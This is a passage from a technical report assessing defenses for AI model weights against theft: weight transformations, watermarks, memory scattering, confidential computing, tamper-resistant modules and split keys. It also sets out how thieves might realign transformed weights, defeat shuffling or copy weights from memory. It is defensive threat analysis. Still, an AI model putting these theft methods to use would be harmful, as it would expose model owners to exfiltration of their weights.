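If the thief copies the query matrix while the operator is using O₁ and the key matrix while the operator is using O₂, the product is W_Qᵀ O₁⁻¹ O₂ W_K. O₁⁻¹ and O₂ no longer cancel, so the stolen layer gives wrong results.

The unchanged product also gives the thief a fixed reference for comparing weights from different periods. Brown and colleagues found that a standard calculation using this product largely realigns the pieces. The thief needs a query matrix and its matching key matrix from the same period, but an intruder who can read the node's memory can usually read both at once.

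In Brown and colleagues' experiments, recovering one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model took only tens of training steps. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, but a thief could work on a few layers at a time. They also added noise to the weights to disrupt the realignment. The noise increased the error by nearly 50% but lowered the model's exam score by 6%, and they expect a skilled attacker to filter it out. They conclude that the defense isn't sufficient alone.

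Many leading models also allow fewer transformations than the equations suggest, because they use rotary position encoding. This rotates the query and key results by angles that depend on each word's position. The rotation comes between the two matrices, so a random O no longer cancels. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that within each attention head, the operator can only rotate and scale pairs of numbers in the query and key matrices. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), this leaves as many free values as the head has dimensions, so a head with 128 dimensions has 128 instead of 16,384. That is still far too many to guess, but a thief who compares weights from two periods has far fewer values to work out.

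The operator can also transform another pair of attention matrices, which carry the content instead of the scores. Tran and colleagues found that this pair still allows the full range of changes that preserve a model's outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of output-preserving transformation, including reordering the units inside a layer. Reordering may not be enough to protect the weights, however. In a different setting, *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack that recovered the weights of two small models despite shuffling.

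Transformations might also hinder tampering. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* studies an attacker who wants to make a small change to a model without knowing its secret transformation. In a simplified model with d internal features, an attacker who rescales those features one at a time achieves on average only 2/(d + 2) of the intended change, or about 0.2% when d is 1,000. An attacker who changes many weights together avoids this limit, so a transformation might spoil a small, prepared edit but wouldn't stop an intruder from retraining the model.

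Even a transformation that nobody could undo would protect only against a thief who collects pieces at different times, because the weights in memory form a complete working model at any moment. On a fast internal link, an intruder could copy the 3.6-terabyte model from the earlier example in 72 seconds, so the operator would have to transform the weights more often than that or limit transfers inside the cluster.

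The defense is more promising for a model spread over several nodes. If the operator gave each copy its own transformation, half of one copy wouldn't work with the other half of a different copy, which relocation can't achieve.

### Unextractable Protocol Models

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest working version of this defense. The system trains and runs a model on computers owned by people who don't trust one another. Each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers. Without protection, an attacker could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every stage.

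Periodically, each pair of neighbouring stages shares a random matrix T. The first stage multiplies its output weights by T, the second multiplies its input weights by T⁻¹, and both then delete T. Stages work together if they come from the same period but not if they come from distant ones.

Suppose a model has ten stages with ten copies of each, and an attacker with 0.1% of the machines gets a new random assignment every period. Over 1,000 periods, the attacker will almost certainly hold every stage at least once. With the transformations, the attacker must hold all ten stages within three consecutive periods, and the chance of that is below one in a trillion, according to the formula in Long and colleagues. These odds may not apply to an intruder in an AI company's cluster, because one inference server can hold every stage at once.

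The overhead was low for a one-billion-parameter model. A transformation every 30 seconds added 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. By comparison, relocating a model every 16 minutes would reduce its service by 22% at the median restart time given earlier. But most of the extra time was spent generating random matrices, and that work grows with roughly the cube of the model's width. A model eight times as wide would need about 500 times as much work per matrix, so the operator would have to prepare the matrices in advance or use them less often.

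Rounding errors also build up. At the reduced precision common in inference, they eventually made the model unusable. Long and colleagues solved this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk, and the outputs then barely changed over 10,000 transformations. However, the disk copy gives a thief another target.

To test the protection, Long and colleagues joined layers from different periods and retrained the result. Restoring its performance took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch. That is a strong result against retraining, but a thief may have a method that needs less computing power. They acknowledge that an attacker who sees the same input pass through the model in both periods could calculate the missing matrix, but they consider this easy to prevent. Their tests don't include the kind of realignment that Brown and colleagues used, and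 they simulated everything on one machine.

### Forensic watermarks

Brown and colleagues tested three changes to weights and prefer forensic watermarks, which are messages hidden in the weights. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but the model's owner can use it to learn when and where a stolen copy was taken.

Their other option was to train the model further so that its weights were harder to compress, but this increased the difficulty by only 3% to 10%. If the compressed file grew by the same percentage, the 188-day theft in the earlier example would take at most 207 days.

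The watermark holds a 128-bit message identifying the time and the server or data centre. The software adds error-correcting bits and spreads the message across randomly chosen weights in one layer, using small changes designed to affect the model's performance as little as possible. This took 0.1 seconds on an A100 GPU. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the full message.

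A real thief would probably alter the weights much more. In their compression experiments, Brown and colleagues retrained the compressed models on 50 million to one billion tokens. They don't report testing whether the watermark survives this process, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. The owner also needs the stolen weights to read the message, so can't read it if the thief keeps the model private.

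Watermarks could still make relocation more useful. An operator who wrote a new watermark into the weights at every move could trace a stolen copy to one node and one relocation period. Writing it would take 0.1 seconds, which is negligible next to a restart of several minutes. The operator would have to sign the weights again each time, because the watermark changes them.

A thief can also use the transformations described above to disguise a stolen model. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) identifies disguised models from matrix products that those transformations leave unchanged. This invariance weakens the moving-target defense, but it helps an owner recognise a stolen model. It does not help the owner determine which copy the thief took.

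### CloakLM and scattered GPU memory

*CloakLM* changes where weights lie in GPU memory without changing their values. It is meant to defend against attackers who read the memory, or the connection between the processor and the GPU, from outside the software that runs the model. They might control another machine in the same data centre or attach a device to the server. They get raw bytes, without the records of which bytes belong to which part of the model. Normally they can work this out anyway, because the software stores weights in long, unbroken stretches and in a predictable order.

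The defense removes these clues in three ways:

1. It loads the model's layers in random order, so the order of the transfers doesn't reveal the model's structure.
2. It scatters the two-megabyte pages of GPU memory that hold the weights, and can reshuffle them at intervals. The GPU's address tables track the pages, so the model runs as before.
3. It fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which leaves a thief less capacity.

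The tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen 3 models with 14 billion and 30 billion, on L40S GPUs with 46 gigabytes of memory each.

| Measure | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous memory, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Contiguous memory, Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 95.6% | 1.6% |
| Rebuilding a model from copied memory in about eight hours | Succeeded at 11 gigabytes | Failed at 64 megabytes |
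| Time to copy 48 gigabytes over the connection | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

Each shuffle took 1.6 to 3 seconds. Overall performance remained stable when the software reshuffled once every 1,500 steps of inference.

The failure at 64 megabytes is less conclusive than it looks, because the attack only tried different arrangements of the memory until the model gave a known correct answer. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, far too many to try. An attacker who could tell from the contents which pages belong together would have a much easier task, and the researchers accept that determined attackers may adapt.

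They also only emulated the attack on the connection, using a small classifier with two possible answers. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of the stolen version from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

*CloakLM* assumes an uncompromised host, which is its most important limitation for an AI cluster. An intruder who controls the operating system or the serving software can read the address tables and put the pages back in order. Relocation is meant to defend against this kind of intruder, so the two defenses cover different threats. CloakLM is more useful to a company that rents accelerators in someone else's data centre than to one that controls its own building.

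Using both would make each move slower. The meaningless traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. For an accelerator with 200 gigabytes of weights, that is 3 minutes 40 seconds, which would more than double the median restart time of 3.5 minutes. The operator could leave out the traffic and keep the shuffling, which works without it.

### AI-MTD and model files

*AI-MTD* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) applies moving-target defense to the model files that companies store and share. After training, the owner's software scrambles the weights and creates a mapping that records how to restore them. An online service stores both the scrambled file and the mapping. A recipient downloads the file, proves its identity to the service, receives the mapping and rebuilds the model. The software also checks a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, to detect changes.

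A thief who gets only the file has the weights in the wrong order. However, the software scrambles the weights when the owner saves the file, not at intervals, so a stolen file and its mapping never go out of date.

In tests on 129 image, text and audio models, the system detected tampering every time. But a hash detects changes whether or not the weights are scrambled, so this result isn't evidence that scrambling helps. The tests didn't measure how hard it would be to restore the weights' original order without the mapping.

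Scrambling a 2.5-gigabyte file took 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for encryption. But the encryption software in that test handled only about 140 megabytes a second, and modern processors can encrypt much faster. At an assumed two gigabytes a second, encrypting the same file would take 1.25 seconds. Encryption also hides the values of the weights, not just their order. Scrambling lets a model-sharing website still read the file's format and general structure, but a company with a secret model doesn't need that.

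An earlier version, Gilkarov and Dubin's *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (2025), also deals with malicious model files. Many models use the Pickle format, which can run commands when a program loads the file. The system rebuilds these files using only permitted operations. This matters for relocation because each new node must load the model again, and a malicious file could give the attacker initial access to every one.

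### Which attackers each defense addresses

The next table compares the defenses by what the attacker is trying to do.

| Attacker | Weight transformation | CloakLM | AI-MTD | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the cluster for the right node | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows the search by less than a factor of two |
| Controls the node and copies all the weights at once | Helps only if the weights change before the copy is complete | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the model moves before the copy is complete |
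| Collects pieces of the weights at different times | Helps until the thief realigns them | No effect | No effect | Limits access, but old pieces stay useful |
| Reads GPU memory from outside the host | No effect on a complete copy | Stopped the attacks tested | No effect | Helps only if the model leaves the affected machine |
| Steals or alters a stored file | No effect | No effect | Helps if the attacker lacks the mapping | No effect |
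| Needs lasting control of a training coordinator | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps if moves are frequent enough |

Weight transformation would add the most to relocation, because it could stop a thief from combining parts stolen on different days. In the earlier example, where the thief had footholds on ten of 1,000 nodes and the weights moved daily, a theft that needed three days of access, not necessarily consecutive, had a 71% chance of success within a year. If the operator also transformed the weights at each move and nobody could realign them, parts taken on different days wouldn't fit together, even if the days were consecutive. The thief would have to copy everything within a single day, so a three-day theft would always fail. The realignment that Brown and colleagues found could push the chance of success back towards 71%, so an operator shouldn't count on this protection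 until someone finds a transformation that resists realignment.

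## Fewer locations, protected hardware and split secrets as alternatives

Relocation takes money and engineering time that an operator could otherwise spend on guarding the machines that hold the weights. The best-known guidance on weight security favours guarding. It also recommends that companies keep the weights in as few places as possible, which directly conflicts with relocation.

### Keeping the weights in few places

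*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses interviews with about 30 experts to define five security levels, each for a more capable attacker than the last. At level two, a company keeps every copy of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access. At level three, which is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, the company keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines that aren't used for anything less secure. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and at most 20 people can make one.

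Every relocation makes a new full copy, so on a strict reading of this rule, moving one copy each day would require 365 approvals a year. Moving all fifty copies in the earlier example each day would require 18,250. Nobody could review fifty requests a day very carefully, and approving them automatically would defeat the purpose of the rule.

The argument for using few locations is that an operator can protect each one more heavily. Suppose an ordinary node has a 1% chance of containing an undetected intruder, and intensive guarding cuts that to 0.1%. If the weights stay on four guarded nodes, the chance that at least one contains an intruder is 0.4%. If the weights move daily among 100 ordinary nodes, that chance is 63%, and almost all of the nodes will have held the weights within a year. Guarding all 100 nodes equally well would cost 25 times as much as guarding four, and the chance of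 an intruder on at least one would still be 9.5%.

Frequent moves also make theft harder to notice. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to detect. A two-terabyte transfer is an obvious warning sign in a cluster where such transfers are rare, but an operator who makes fifty a day could easily miss one more.

The argument for relocation is that guarding can fail. RAND expects the most capable states to know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, and a fixed location gives them unlimited time to prepare. If they take over a guarded node without being noticed, they keep it until someone rebuilds it. This argument is strong for a training coordinator, which an attacker may want to control for weeks, but weak for weights, which an attacker on a fast link can copy in minutes.

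RAND also recommends independent layers of security, two at level three and eight at level five, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Relocation wouldn't qualify as an independent layer, because it depends on a secure orchestrator and on destinations free of intruders.

An operator could follow RAND's advice and still relocate weights within a small, well-guarded group of nodes, because a "location" can be much larger than a node. At level four, RAND lets the protected area be a single device or a whole data centre, and suggests limiting everything that leaves it to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. If each node were its own protected area, moving the weights once would use up 20 years of that allowance. Moves inside a protected data centre wouldn't count towards it. However, an attacker would have few places to search in such a small group.

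### Newer guidance from RAND and the SL5 Task Force

RAND doesn't list relocation among the measures for any of its five security levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques behind AI progress. It contrasts weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers, with these techniques, which are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, so that fewer places hold an insight and fewer people know all of it.

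The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for Security Level 5, RAND's highest level, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It adapts NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that includes relocation. This first version concentrates on the buildings, hardware and staffing that a company must plan years ahead. Relocation falls outside that focus because a company could add it later in software.

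The standard's *security architecture* protects the weights with Weight Enclaves, which separate systems that can directly access them from the rest of an already protected network. Its *open questions* include whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are working on the standard and its technical roadmap, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders.

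This guidance comes from a small group of people, so its consistency is weaker evidence than the same advice from unconnected groups would be. Sella Nevo led the 2024 RAND report, co-wrote the 2026 one and, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, called for a national effort to reach the highest level. The guidance also rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. RAND's interviewees disagreed widely about the top two levels, and some thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

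### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing protects a running program from whoever controls the server's operating system, who can normally read everything in the server's memory. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never receives. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection by encrypting their connections to the processor and to one another.

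The weights reach a protected machine in four steps:

1. The machine starts the approved software in an isolated area.
2. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the processor's report includes a measurement of the software that started.
3. A key server checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the software is on its approved list.
4. The key server sends the decryption key to the isolated area, which decrypts the weights.

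The second and third steps are attestation, which addresses relocation's worst problem, the chance that a move delivers the weights to an attacker. An intruder who controls only the node's operating system can't read the weights when they arrive, and one who has altered the approved software never gets the key. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposes going further and encrypting weights so that only particular authorised GPUs can decrypt them, which would make a stolen file useless to the thief.

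*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the performance loss from confidential computing by running the same work with and without it on one machine with eight B200 GPUs.

| Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well-tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well-tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well-tuned software | About 3% |
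| Inference with standard or poorly suited settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPUs compute as fast as before, but communicating with them takes longer. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds more, and producing one token can require more than a hundred instructions. Bundling these instructions into a single submission avoids most of the delay. In a simplified test, it reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Training slows down more than inference because its GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

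Other measurements are less favourable. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that the same serving software lost about 10% of its performance on one recent GPU and about 26% on a much faster one. The faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner, but the encrypted link to the processor doesn't speed up to match. An operator who buys new hardware without adapting the software could therefore lose a larger share of performance with each upgrade.

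The fifty copies in the earlier example use 800 accelerators, which cost about $21 million a year at $3 an hour. Losing 1% to 3% of their output to confidential computing would cost $210,000 to $630,000 a year. Daily relocation would cost $420,000 with one spare pair of nodes, whose location an attacker could predict, or $4.2 million with ten pairs. Well-tuned confidential computing is the better purchase for inference. For a training run on 16,384 accelerators, a loss of 10% to 13% would cost $43 million to $56 million a year, far more than the $7.2 million for pausing one minute every hour to move the coordinator. The estimate of the training loss is rough because it extends a test on eight GPUs to thousands.

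It is practical to relocate models and also run them on protected hardware. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted data reaches each GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a two-terabyte model spread over 16 GPUs would load in about 12.5 seconds, while a typical restart takes several minutes. Asad and Grunseid didn't time attestation or the start-up of the protected machine. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues in which replacing one model with another took longer in confidential mode, so moving a model probably would too.

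### What confidential computing leaves exposed

Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted inside GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, but tested only performance and took the security as given. *CloakLM* says the weights are unencrypted because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. If so, someone who attached a probe to the hardware or bypassed its firmware could read them. RAND also warned in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs didn't protect against physical attacks. An operator should assume that an attacker with physical access can read the weights, although shuffling their layout in memory could make a raw copy harder to use.

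The protection is also limited to the linked hardware. If a model spans several machines and one of them lacks confidential mode, that machine exposes its part of the weights. Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine, so their figures don't include the overhead of protecting traffic between machines.

Attestation checks which software started but doesn't check it for flaws. An attacker who exploits a bug in the approved serving program is inside the protected area and can read whatever the program can. RAND therefore wants the area to run only audited code that can output nothing except the model's answers. Modern serving software is large and changes often, so auditing it all would be difficult. An egress limit would still slow an attacker who got through.

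### A tamper-resistant weight module

*AI Security Priorities* describes a secure weight module as a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. It would use no general-purpose software. Users could send it text and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading out the weights.

The idea for a weight module comes from hardware security modules, which banks and certificate authorities use to store keys. These modules can sign a document with a key without revealing it. A weight module would have to use terabytes of weights without revealing them, and it would need the computing power of a GPU. In the proposed design, one region of memory accepts the weights once and a separate region handles questions and answers. Fixed circuits between the regions prevent the weights from crossing. An independent monitor stops the chip if it performs an unexpected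 operation, and the casing erases the secrets if someone tries to open it.

The module would have no operating system or drivers, so an attacker would have far fewer flaws to exploit, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its main protections work. But nobody has built one, and a complete module is probably several years from production. Making it tamper-resistant against leading states would alone take an estimated 18 months to four years. The module would also not prevent distillation, because a rival could still train a model on the protected model's answers.

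A module of this kind would leave little room for relocation. If the weights can't leave the device, the operator can only send users' requests to a different module. RAND, which proposed a similar device in 2024, left open whether modules should be able to copy weights to one another. Copying would let a company add capacity quickly, but it would also create a way for the weights to get out.

### The 2026 ranking of security priorities

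*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026 by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and the weight module eighth. More than 20 leaders and experts contributed to the agenda, but the importance scores came from a workshop of 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society.

The organisers began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. Workshop participants added ideas, the organisers merged duplicates, and the participants scored each project from 1 to 5. The organisers then converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Confidential computing averaged 42.7, the average that four 5s and seven 4s would give. Participants agreed more closely about it than about most projects.

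Both hardware projects scored low on cost-effectiveness, with 0.02 for confidential computing and 0.03 for the weight module, compared with 2.29 for a shared library of security guidance. The organisers divided each project's importance by the effort required, which seven other experts estimated, and by one more than the number of existing projects. The formula measures the value of starting another project in the field, so a low score doesn't mean a company should avoid using existing confidential computing.

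Relocation isn't among the 20 projects in the agenda's table of scores. Workshop participants scored 68 projects, so relocation may have ranked lower, or nobody may have suggested it. Either way, it wasn't one of their main priorities.

Several authors declared financial interests. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessment to AI companies and helped design the study. Lahav and Nevo also own shares in the company. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. These interests are most relevant to the recommendations about testing, auditing and agents, and less relevant to the two hardware projects. RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

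### Splitting a key between several machines

An operator can also protect a secret by ensuring that no single machine holds it. Shamir's secret sharing splits a key into shares, a set number of which are needed to rebuild it. Fewer shares reveal nothing about the key. OpenAI mentions that certificate authorities use this method for their master keys, so that several people must cooperate to use a key.

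In a small example, a secret is split among three holders so that any two can recover it. The secret is 7, and all results are remainders after division by 11. The operator picks a random number, here 3, and gives holder x the share 7 + 3x, so holders 1, 2 and 3 receive 10, 2 and 5. Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 18, or a remainder of 7. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because a share of 10 is equally compatible with every possible secret.

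An attacker who moves between machines could still collect two shares on different days. Periodic refresh prevents this by changing the shares without changing the secret:

1. Each holder picks a random number r and sends every holder x, including itself, the value r × x.
2. Each holder adds the values it has received to its share.
3. Each holder deletes its old share.

If the three random numbers add up to 2, the shares change as follows:

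| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The new shares still give 7. But a thief who took holder 1's share before the refresh and holder 2's share after it has 10 and 6, which give 3 instead of 7.

To see the size of the benefit in a larger example, suppose each of five servers has an independent 1% chance of being broken into each week, and the operator removes any intruder at the end of the week.

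| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key within a year |
|---|---|
| Whole key on one server | 41% |
| Whole key moves among the five servers each week | 41% |
| Five shares, any three needed, never refreshed | 33% |
| Five shares, any three needed, refreshed weekly | 0.05% |

Moving the whole key doesn't help here, because whichever server has it faces the same risk. Splitting the key helps only a little unless the operator also refreshes the shares. The last figure assumes that the break-ins are independent. If all five servers run the same software under the same administrator, one flaw or one stolen password could expose every share at once. The operator should therefore give the servers different software and separate administrators.

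Refreshing also doesn't change the key, so the operator doesn't have to re-encrypt any files. With threshold cryptography, the holders can jointly sign or decrypt data without ever assembling the key. An operator could use these joint signatures to enforce the voting between training coordinators described earlier.

The method suits keys much better than weights. Each share is as large as the secret, so five shares of a 32-byte key take up 160 bytes, and a refresh sends 640 bytes over the network. For a two-terabyte model, the shares would take up 10 terabytes and each refresh would send 40 terabytes. An operator might accept that for a backup copy, but accelerators need the actual weights to run the model, so some machine would have to put the shares back together. Methods exist for computing directly on shares, but the machines have to exchange so much data at each step that these methods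 are far too slow for serving a large model to the public.

Spreading a model's layers over several nodes isn't secret sharing, because a thief who steals half of the layers gets half of the model. If a secret is split into five shares and three are needed to recover it, a thief with two shares learns nothing about it.

### Comparing the defenses

The table gives the likely effect of each defense used alone. The weight module's column describes its design, since nobody has tested one.

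| Attacker | Few guarded locations | Confidential computing | Weight module | Split key with refresh | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider searching the network | Fewer machines to attack and easier monitoring | A break-in to the host doesn't expose the weights | Very little software to attack | Must find and break into several holders | Search takes less than twice as long |
| Intruder with lasting footholds | Helps if the footholds are on other machines | Helps unless the approved software has a flaw | Blocks copying | Helps unless enough holders fall between refreshes | Helps against long attacks, but makes short thefts more likely |
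| Compromised orchestrator | Helps if it doesn't manage the guarded machines | Key server refuses unapproved software | Can't order the weights out | Helps if it doesn't manage the holders | Fails, because the attacker can see or choose the location |
| Insider | Fewer people have access | Blocks administrators who can't change the approved software | Nobody can read the weights | Several people must cooperate | Little effect on someone with valid access |
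| Physical access | Fewer rooms to guard | Partial, because GPU memory may be readable | Erases its secrets if opened | Helps if holders are in different buildings | Helps only if the secret leaves before the attacker copies it |

A split key protects only stored files, so it leaves the weights on inference servers exposed in every row.

Relocation adds most to the other defenses when an attacker wants to keep control of a training coordinator. Guarding and confidential computing make a break-in less likely, but neither removes an intruder who has exploited a flaw in the coordinator's own software. Moving the coordinator to a freshly rebuilt node removes the intruder, at least until they break in again.

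Relocation could also help protect the holders of a split key. At each refresh, the operator could start the five holders on different machines, so that an attacker couldn't spend months preparing to break into known ones. If the holders moved daily, an attacker with footholds on ten of 1,000 nodes would have about a 0.3% chance within a year of controlling three of them at once, compared with 97% for reaching a whole key that moved daily. If the holders stayed in place, that chance would be 0.0007%. Moving them is therefore worthwhile only if the operator is more worried about an attacker who targets the holders than about one who waits for them to arrive.
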